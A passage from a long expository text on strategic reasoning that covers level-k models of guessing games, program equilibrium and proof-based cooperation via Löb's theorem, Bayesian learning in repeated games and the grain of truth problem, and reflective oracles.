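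In an experiment published in 1995, Rosemarie Nagel had 67 people play the two-thirds version in groups of 15 to 18. In the first round the average guess was about 37 and the median was 33. Many guesses were near 33 or 22, and no one chose zero. Choosing zero would have been a mistake, since the target was two thirds of 37, or about 25. Over four rounds the guesses fell towards zero.

Nagel's explanation became the level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), each player instead thinks that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The share of players at level k is

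f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. A level-2 player then thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects them to average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as the ends of a range, which depends on how well players can see the levels further below their own.

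Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted data from many games. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) gave 88 people 16 different two-person guessing games, which made it easier to tell the levels apart. Forty-three people each made guesses that closely matched one rule: 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium.

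A single guess is weak evidence of how deeply someone has thought. A player who guesses 40 may have started with a different idea of level 0 and taken two thirds of 60, and one who guesses 33 may be able to reason much further but expect that the others won't. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) therefore uses the messages that team-mates send to justify their suggestions. A player who writes "They will all go for a number of about 50–55" and suggests 35 is at level 1. A player who expects the others to choose 40 as their response to 60, and so suggests two thirds of 40, is at level 2.

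Another approach is to have only two people play. The lower guess then always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. Brit Grosskopf and Nagel reported in 2008 that about 10% of students and 37% of professionals at academic conferences chose zero. Doubts about the opponent's reasoning can't explain the other guesses, so many people evidently didn't understand how the game worked.

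*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used the two-player version to identify strong reasoners, and a larger contest to compare how people play against other people and against language models. People guessed lower against the models, mainly because strong reasoners chose zero more often. The same people stopped reasoning at different depths depending on how far they expected their opponents to go, so a player's measured level depends partly on her expectations and is not a fixed limit on her ability.

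Language models also guess differently for different opponents. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), most of the more advanced models guessed lower when the prompt described the other players as AI models than when it described them as people. This shows only that a model's output depends on how the prompt describes the opponents, though the paper interprets it as a sign of self-awareness. The game is also a famous puzzle whose textbook answer is zero, so a model may be recalling that answer rather than working it out. To make recall less likely, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguised the game in its instructions to the models.

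Cutting off the reasoning ends Holmes's regress, but it makes his choice depend on whether he takes an odd or an even number of steps. In the guessing game, someone who misjudges the others by one level misses by a few points, whereas the same mistake would send Holmes to the wrong station.

### Programs that read each other

Programs may be able to inspect one another's reasoning, whereas people have to guess. Researchers usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so rational players both defect, although each would do better if both cooperated.

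In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz developed it further and defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. For example, suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 because the other player's program defects.

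This program avoids the regress because it compares two texts and predicts nothing. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any outcome in which each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she knows their strategies and responds as well as she can. They need an exact copy of the other program's code but don't need to understand it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

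### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues analysed a program they call FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if there is a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. (Logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.) Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent. Each needs a proof about the result of the other's search for a proof, which looks like the simulation loop again. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

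The notation □S means "there is a proof of S". Löb's theorem is that arithmetic can prove "if □S, then S" only when it can prove S itself. This is surprising, because "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" seems like it should be provable for every S. If S is 0 = 1, then "if □S, then S" amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

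Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the two programs' code, arithmetic proves that if □A then B, and that if □B then A.
2. It follows that if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, arithmetic proves that if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

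Both programs cooperate because there is a proof that each does. Neither has to simulate the other, since facts about the searches can be proved without running them. The argument favours cooperation because a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, but defects simply because it has found no such proof.

As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can cooperate with FairBots written in other programming languages. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It looks for this second proof with slightly stronger axioms, since otherwise it couldn't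 cooperate with itself. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* studies FairBots that check only proofs up to length k, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. It adds that a computer has now checked the proof of Löbian cooperation. Proof requires the most transparency, because a program must be able to prove things about the other program's code. This may be difficult or impossible if the other program is a large neural network.

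### Simulation that stops at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the simulation loop by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every step. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. The innermost copy cooperates and every copy outside it does the same, so both players always cooperate.

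An opponent might try to exploit the chance of unconditional cooperation. If it cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs above, the opponent expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q,

which is highest at q = 1 whenever ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, always defecting earns 1.1 and always cooperating earns 2. Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

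Simulating another program requires a working copy of it but no understanding of its code, so programs that behave alike get the same treatment even if they are written differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program even cooperates with proof-based ones. However, the simulation is reliable only if the other program can't tell it from the real game and behave better in the simulation.

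With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts up to two new simulations at a time. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average, so if ε is small they multiply and may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. A program passes each simulation only a later part of the sequence, so the simulation stops sooner. The programs can then support any achievable outcome that gives every player more than her minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, simulation can't support everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can. A reflective oracle would end the loop without any simulation.

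Reading each other's programs would not help Holmes and Moriarty. It helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players gain from cooperation, but in the chase one man's gain is the other's loss. Moriarty's minimax payoff is 40 and Holmes's is −40, so no program equilibrium can improve on the 1944 solution for either man. Holmes could even let Moriarty read his program, as long as it chose the station at random and Moriarty couldn't see the draw.

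## Bayesian learning about an opponent who is also learning

Players might learn from repeated play what Aumann and Brandenburger's result requires them to know, and so reach an equilibrium without anyone assuming one at the start. Game theorists study this possibility with an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every past action, and discounts future payoffs by a factor δ < 1 per round. Her prior covers the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game. Each strategy specifies how he will react to what he sees, and therefore how he learns.

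She chooses a strategy that is a best response to her prior. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this automatically makes her a Bayesian learner. If she keeps to the strategy, then after any history she thought possible, the rest of the strategy is a best response to her beliefs updated by Bayes' rule.

### When forecasts merge with the truth

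Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players eventually predict each other accurately if their priors don't rule out what really happens. The exact condition, called absolute continuity, is that every event with positive probability under the players' true strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. An event can be any set of infinite courses of play, such as all those in which Odd shows heads every day from some day on.

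A simpler condition guarantees this. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. If that weight is w, the player's beliefs give every event at least w times its true probability, so nothing that can happen gets a probability of zero.

Absolute continuity can hold without a grain of truth. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability 0.3 on the first day and tails on every later day. Even knows all of this except the 0.3, and has a prior spread evenly between 0 and 1 for that number. Even therefore puts zero weight on exactly 0.3, so there is no grain of truth. But absolute continuity holds, because only two sequences of Odd's coins are possible and Even gives each a probability of 1/2.

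The proof uses a theorem about merging opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The argument is short when Even's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Let M(h) be the probability Even initially assigned to the history h so far, let μ(h) be the true probability of h, and let R = M(h)/μ(h).

1. R never falls below w, because M(h) is at least w·μ(h) for every history.
2. On average, R doesn't rise from one round to the next. Each possible next action multiplies R by the action's forecast probability divided by its true probability. The average of these factors, weighted by the true probabilities, is at most 1.
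3. By the martingale convergence theorem, a non-negative quantity that doesn't rise on average approaches a limit with probability one.
4. The limit of R is at least w, so it is above zero. Late in the game, R therefore changes only by a factor close to 1 however many more rounds pass. That factor is the forecast probability of everything that happens in those rounds, divided by its true probability.

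Even's forecasts of the whole future, not only of the next round, therefore merge with the truth. Blackwell and Dubins assumed only absolute continuity, which keeps the limit above zero with probability one even if no single w works for every history.

A grain of truth also limits the total error. In a game with two actions, the expected sum of the squared errors in Even's next-round forecasts is at most ½ ln(1/w) over the whole game. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 6.9, so on average Even's forecasts are off by more than 0.1 in at most about 690 rounds.

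Even if both players forecast actual play accurately, their strategies may not form an equilibrium, because a player may be wrong about how the other would respond to moves that are never made. If Ann and Bob cooperate forever, Ann never finds out how Bob would have reacted to a defection. If her forecasts of actual play are exact but she is wrong about his reaction, we can replace Bob's strategy with one that produces the same play but reacts to any departure by Ann in the way she expects. Play stays the same because she never departs from it, and her strategy is now a best response to his. Replacing Ann's strategy in the same way to match Bob's expectations gives a Nash equilibrium with the same course of play. Real forecasts are only nearly exact, so the equilibrium is approximate, meaning that neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

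This is one equilibrium of the repeated game, which may have many. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibrium outcomes, and the players' priors help determine which one they reach.

### A list that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their theorem with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues go through the example again in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Each player believes that the other is using a grim-trigger strategy, which defects forever once the opponent has defected. The strategy g₁ always defects, g₂ cooperates once and then defects, g₃ cooperates twice and then defects, and so on, while g∞ never defects first.

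Suppose Ann gives g∞ a prior probability of 1/2, g₁ 1/4, g₂ 1/8, g₃ 1/16 and so on. If both players cooperate in the first round, she can rule out g₁. The remaining strategies had a total probability of 3/4, so Bayes' rule divides each of their probabilities by 3/4. That raises g∞ from 1/2 to 2/3 and g₂ from 1/8 to 1/6. Further rounds of cooperation make her steadily more confident:

| Rounds of cooperation so far | Probability of g∞ | Chance that Bob defects next |
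|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), Ann can compare defecting now with waiting one more round. Cooperating now costs her 1, whatever Bob does. In return, if Bob cooperates both now and in the next round, she can defect then and get 3 instead of 1. If C is the probability that he cooperates in both rounds, waiting is better when

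2δC > 1.

With δ = 0.9, C has to exceed about 0.56. It starts at 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625 and rises to 5/6 × 9/10 = 0.75 after one round of cooperation. It keeps rising, so she never wants to defect first, and her best response is g∞. If her prior were more suspicious, with a probability of 0.9 on g₃ and nearly all the rest on g∞, she would choose g₂, cooperating once and then defecting just before she expected Bob to.

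Both of these best responses are on the list, as is the best response to any other prior over the list. As long as both players have cooperated, Ann's only information is how long the cooperation has lasted, so her plan reduces to choosing a round in which to defect first, or never doing so. Once anyone has defected, every strategy on the list defects forever, so she expects her opponent to defect and defects too. If both players give every strategy on the list some weight, each player's prior therefore has a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

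However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit for tat is added to the list, a player's best response may no longer be on it. If she thinks her opponent may be using tit for tat, she could gain by defecting and later returning to cooperation, in the hope that he will too. No grim-trigger strategy does that.

### Two players who each expect a biased coin

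A natural prior fails in matching pennies. Suppose that Even and Odd each believe the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the opponent has shown heads k times in n rounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the opponent will show heads next.

Odd then shows the side that Even seems less likely to show, and Even shows the side that Odd seems more likely to show. Neither has any reason to give up a win now to gain in later rounds, because each believes that what happens in the game doesn't affect the other's coin. To settle ties, suppose that Even slightly prefers winning with heads and Odd slightly prefers winning with tails.

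| Day | Even's forecast of heads from Odd | Even shows | Odd's forecast of heads from Even | Odd shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1/4 | tails | 1/2 | tails |
| 4 | 1/5 | tails | 2/5 | heads |
| 5 | 1/3 | tails | 1/3 | heads |
| 6 | 3/7 | tails | 2/7 | heads |
| 7 | 1/2 | heads | 1/4 | heads |
| 8 | 5/9 | heads | 1/3 | heads |

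The history determines each action, so the true probability of heads is always 0 or 1. On day 8, for example, Even gives heads a probability of 5/9, although Odd is certain to show it. The runs of heads and tails grow longer, but each player still shows heads about half the time in the long run. Both forecasts therefore approach 1/2, and each is off by about 1/2 almost every day.

If Odd really had been tossing a biased coin, Even's forecasts would have converged to the bias. A player can learn any strategy the prior includes, but the best response to the prior is a strategy it leaves out. Nachbar (2003) remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

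Economists call this way of playing fictitious play, in which each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. An outside observer who recorded only those frequencies would see the Nash equilibrium. But Foster and Young (2001) stress in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that the players may never use equilibrium strategies or learn to predict each other.

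### The grain of truth problem

The two examples differ in whether the class of strategies that the players consider possible also contains their best responses. Finding a reasonably large class that does is called the grain of truth problem. A class containing only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution, because each player is certain from the start, and correct, about what the other will do, so neither has anything to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because for any forecasting method Even uses, the diagonal argument provides a strategy for Odd that contradicts the forecast every round. No prior therefore lets Even learn to predict every possible opponent.

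Nachbar's published article, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), showed that many classes between these extremes fail too. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which a journal published in 2005, extended the result. It gives each player a set of strategies and considers three requirements:

- Learnability: whichever strategies the players use from their sets, each player's next-round forecasts become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
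- Consistency: each player's set contains a strategy that is as close as desired to a best response to her beliefs, and remains so after every history she considers possible.
- Diversity: take any deterministic strategy in one player's set and any rule that translates her actions into the opponent's actions. The opponent's set must contain a deterministic strategy that makes the translated move in almost every round they play. Also, for any strategy that randomises, the same set must contain a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the original gives at least some fixed probability.

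Nachbar derives diversity from caution and symmetry. A cautious player who thinks Odd might follow some rule should also allow for the same rule with heads and tails exchanged, which is no harder to carry out. Symmetry means that both players can construct strategies in the same ways. Any standard limit on complexity produces sets that qualify, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all strategies that a computer program can carry out.

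Nachbar proved that in many games no beliefs allow the sets to meet all three requirements. If the players are sufficiently impatient, this is true whenever neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. However patient the players are, it is also true if the most each can guarantee with one fixed action is less than her minimax payoff. Matching pennies meets this condition because a fixed action guarantees only −1 and the minimax payoff is 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games meet it too.

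In matching pennies the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any deterministic strategy s in Even's set. By diversity, Odd's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite of Even's coin in almost every round against s. Nachbar calls it the "evil twin" of s.
2. If Even used s and Odd used the evil twin, learnability implies that Even would come to forecast Odd's coins accurately, and so would expect to keep losing.
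3. Even could get an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, so continuing with s would not be a best response.
4. No deterministic strategy in Even's set can therefore satisfy consistency. A strategy that randomises is a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too. Even's set contains one of these, and it has just failed.

Odd never has to use the evil twin. Even's beliefs only have to be capable of learning it.

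The players' best responses lie outside the sets, where their forecasts may or may not be accurate, so Nachbar claims only that we cannot rule out their failing to predict each other. The theorem does rule out one justification of equilibrium, that players reach it merely because they have broad, cautious priors and respond optimally to them. If the priors cover every strategy up to some limit on complexity, the best response exceeds that limit, much as Legg's predictors have to be about as complex as the sequences they learn.

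The grim-trigger example is consistent with these results. Neither version of the theorem applies to it, because defection is a dominant action in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Small random changes to the payoffs

Players might still have some clever prior that is not diverse in Nachbar's sense, but Foster and Young's theorem makes no assumption about priors. It starts with a two-player game of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small amount drawn independently from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only her own payoffs, which then stay fixed.

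Foster and Young proved that if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play fails to come close to Nash equilibrium. This holds for perfectly rational players with any discount factors below 1 and any way of forecasting from observed actions. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts tends to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts.

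The argument is simplest if the players care only about the current round. If both forecasts are nearly right, at least one player must be choosing at random, for the same reason as in the equilibrium of matching pennies. A rational player chooses at random only when exactly indifferent between the actions.

Exact indifference almost never happens. Suppose that Even gets 1 + x for matching on heads and the other payoffs are unchanged. If Even forecasts heads from Odd with probability q, the two sides are equally good only when

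q(1 + x) − (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, which gives x = 2/q − 4.

A forecast of 0.49 makes Even indifferent only if x is exactly 2/0.49 − 4, or about 0.082. Even's forecast can't depend on x, because x contains no information about Odd. There are only countably many finite histories, so Even can make only countably many forecasts, and each makes Even indifferent at only one value of x. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting any of these values. Therefore, at least one player is making a bad forecast in every round.

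James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Patient players are harder to deal with, because they might predict each other by using strategies that depend on each other's moves and involve no randomness. Foster and Young ruled this out in three steps:

1. If both players learned to predict, there would be a long stretch in which both forecasts were nearly always right. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, so each must expect about zero.
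2. If either were nearly certain to show one side in some round of the stretch, the other would foresee it, win that round and toss a fair coin afterwards. That would earn clearly more than zero, so both must be randomising in every round.
3. Even must then be indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, this is possible for at most one value of a particular combination of Even's payoffs, given the rest, and the chance of drawing that value is zero.

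This result doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's. Absolute continuity would make the forecasts accurate, so in these games it must fail for at least one player, whatever their priors. Foster and Young also extend the result beyond games of pure conflict. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so random changes that follow one can turn any finite game into one where prediction fails. The theorem then gives a positive but possibly small probability of failure.

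### What each reply gives up

Foster and Young's proof depends on perfect rationality. If x is 0.04 and Odd tosses a fair coin, Even earns 0.02 a round by always showing heads and 0.01 by tossing a fair coin. A perfect maximiser has to take the extra 0.01, so Even's next move is certain and Odd can exploit it. If both players ignored such small differences, both could toss fair coins and forecast each other correctly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) describes players who respond almost as well as possible to a hypothesis about the opponent, test it often against recent play and adopt a new one when it fails. These players give up exact best responses and also Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian can't adopt a hypothesis that her prior ruled out.

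Approximate optimisation alone doesn't avoid the conflict in Nachbar's theorem. The 1997 article left open the case where players both randomise and accept nearly the best payoff, and Nachbar later showed that the conflict remains if the loss they accept is small enough. Allowing more bad forecasts doesn't help much either, because the proof works even if a player predicts accurately for just one long enough stretch of the game.

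A bigger change is to stop requiring players to predict the particular opponent they face. Odd's choice may depend on payoffs that Even can't see. A forecast of 1/2 can then be the correct probability given everything Even knows, although Odd is certain what to do. Jordan showed that if players have rational expectations about each other's payoffs, such forecasts approach the set of Nash equilibria. Foster and Young accept this, but point out that the forecasts are still wrong about almost every actual opponent. Calibrated forecasts only have to match long-run frequencies, which is a still weaker requirement.

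Other theorists choose the priors so that learning works. In Jordan's 1991 work, the players are already in equilibrium in a larger game in which payoffs are private. Each player knows what the other would do with any given payoffs and has to learn only what those payoffs are. This explains how players learn within an equilibrium, but not how they reached it.

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman 2022) keeps Nachbar's diverse sets but weakens the learnability requirement. Suppose two players each get 1 if they show different sides of a coin and −1 if they show the same side. The evil twin of any deterministic strategy is then an exact copy of it. But a player using the copy would lose every round too, and would stop once he could predict the play. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the course of play that their own best responses produce. This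 removes the conflict in many coordination games, but the conflict remains in matching pennies, at least for impatient players, because Odd gains by contradicting Even.

For example, suppose the two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road meet every day, and each believes that the other chooses a side by tossing a coin of unknown bias. Each starts with a forecast of 5/9 for "left" and gives it as much weight as four and a half earlier meetings. So both keep left, and their forecasts rise to 7/11, then 9/13, and on towards 1. Always keeping left is one of the strategies they thought possible, since a coin could be biased to land the same way every time. Their priors give an endless run of "left" a probability of zero, so absolute continuity fails, but their next-day forecasts still converge to the truth.

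This success depends on the drivers' initial beliefs. Suppose the first driver assigns probability 5/9 to the other keeping left, and the second assigns 4/9. The first then keeps left and the second keeps right. Each sees the other on the side they thought less likely, so the probabilities become 5/11 and 6/11, and both drivers switch sides the next day. On the third day both switch back, and they continue this way forever, never choosing the same side. Norman shows that suitable beliefs exist in coordination games, but does not show that every reasonable pair of beliefs is suitable.

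Leike and colleagues instead keep the broad priors and exact best responses, but drop the requirement that every strategy be computable. They allow strategies to use a reflective oracle, so their class contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to priors over the class.

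## Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A class of strategies solves the grain of truth problem only if it contains best responses to priors over that same class. The class of all strategies that a computer program can carry out does not meet this condition. A player who gives weight to all of them has to average their forecasts, and no program can compute that average, for the same reason that no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

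Giving the programs a more powerful device to consult, which computability theorists call an oracle, does not close the gap if the oracle's answers are deterministic. A halting oracle, for example, correctly answers whether any ordinary program will ever finish. But if players can consult it, so can their opponents' programs, and it cannot answer the same question about those programs. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), however powerful a deterministic oracle is, the programs that consult it can never compute the best predictor for their own class.

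### An oracle that can answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) therefore proposed an oracle that answers some questions at random. The programs in the theory are probabilistic, meaning they can toss coins as they run, and they can also consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with a probability above a given fraction p. M may itself consult the oracle, even about M.

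Suppose first that M always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1. Let O(M, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and p,

- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M outputs 1 with a probability below p.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer yes, answer no, or choose between them at random with any probability. It chooses independently each time, so a program that asks the same question twice may get two different answers.

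The contrary program is a test case for this definition. It queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer yes, which would make a equal to 1.
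- If a is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always answer no, which would make a equal to 0.
- If a is 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question yes half the time and no half the time.

The feedback map for the contrarian who turned left or right had no fixed point. Here the outcome is 1 − a, which is continuous in a and has a fixed point at 1/2. The program still does the opposite of whatever answer it gets, but the question was about the probability of a 1, and when that probability is exactly 1/2, neither answer is wrong.

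Another program could query the oracle twice and output 0 only if both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a². The oracle is consistent only if this equals ½, so a must be √½, or about 0.71. A program can change the probability with which the oracle has to answer yes, but the oracle always has a consistent answer.

### Programs that never finish

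Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without any output. A reflective oracle must then have a crossover value q from 0.3 to 0.5. It answers yes whenever p is below q and no whenever p is above q. In effect, the oracle divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

Another program can find q by repeated halving, asking about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions locate q to within a thousandth. Wyeth and colleagues call the probabilities q for 1 and 1 − q for 0 the completion of M. Leike and colleagues had used a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise anywhere in the gap from 0.3 to 0.5, so the search could end at different points on different runs.

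Completion makes it possible to list strategies without first checking which programs finish. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, but listing every program is easy. With a reflective oracle, every program on the full list defines a proper probability distribution, including the ones that get stuck.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues looks for a fixed point among all possible sets of answers. Give every program M a value v(M) from 0 to 1, which stands for its probability of outputting 1, and give every question a probability of yes. Then revise both:

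1. For the question (M, p), the new probability of yes is 1 if v(M) is above p and 0 if v(M) is below p. If they are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. The new value of M comes from looking one step ahead. If M stops with an output, its value is that output. If it makes an ordinary step of calculation, it takes the value of the state it moves to. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, it takes the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

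An assignment that this revision can leave unchanged gives a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that one exists. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the probability of yes jumps from 0 to 1 as v(M) passes p, but Kakutani's covers maps that return a range of values at some points. Here, any probability is allowed when v(M) equals p, which fills the jump in the graph with a vertical line, so the graph can't skip over the fixed point. Because there are infinitely many programs and questions, the proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities.

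For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof. It requires that the programs query the oracle only on questions in the set, and only a limited number of times. The proof constructs an ordinary game in which some of the players' equilibrium probabilities are the oracle's answers, so any method for finding Nash equilibria can also find those answers.

### Approximating the oracle

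The general proof shows that a reflective oracle exists without providing a way to find one. Leike and colleagues found a search that converges to one:

1. Put all possible questions in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, choose tentative answers to the first k questions, with every probability of yes a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the tentative answers, and check whether the results already contradict any of them.
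4. If they don't, go on to the next stage, where each earlier answer may change by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If every possible continuation fails the check, go back and try a different set of answers.

Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding off its answers gives one path through the search that never fails. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search backtracks to each stage only finitely often. The answers therefore eventually settle, which makes the oracle limit-computable. But someone running the search can't tell at any stage whether it will later backtrack, so she never knows how good her current answers are.

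No better search could give her an error bound. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's probability of yes to within 1/3. A new contrary program could then calculate that probability for the question about itself instead of consulting the oracle, and output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program tosses no coins, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer yes with probability 0 or 1. The calculated probability is within 1/3 of the true one, so it falls on the same side of 1/2, and the program contradicts the oracle. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle is not computable, and that programs can't rely on one to work as a halting oracle.

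### Choosing an action with one question

A player can use the oracle to find a best response without simulating anyone. Scale her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let V(heads) and V(tails) be what she expects from each action. She describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If heads is better the answer is yes, and if tails is better the answer is no. If they are equally good the answer may be random, but then either action is a best response.

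In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If Odd shows heads with probability q, then Even's V(heads) is q, V(tails) is 1 − q and the formula gives q. Even therefore asks whether Odd is more likely than not to show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes. By the same calculation, Odd asks whether Even is more likely than not to show tails, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

Any q other than 1/2 leads to the same contradiction as in the equilibrium of this game, so the oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time.

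This also removes the puzzle of why indifferent players would randomise with exactly the equilibrium probabilities. Each player asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer, so the randomness comes from the oracle, not from a player's decision to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any one-round game between such players, the oracle's answers to their questions are reflective exactly when the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

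### A class that contains its own best responses

Learning in a repeated game requires more, because the players don't start out knowing each other's programs. The construction has four steps:

1. Fix one reflective oracle and list all the programs that can consult it. Each program reads the history so far and, after completion, gives a probability for every possible next action, so each one is a strategy. The class includes every computable strategy, because a program doesn't have to consult the oracle.
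2. Give every strategy in the class a positive prior weight. The average of their forecasts, updated by Bayes' rule, is also in the class, because a program can find each strategy's forecast by repeated halving.
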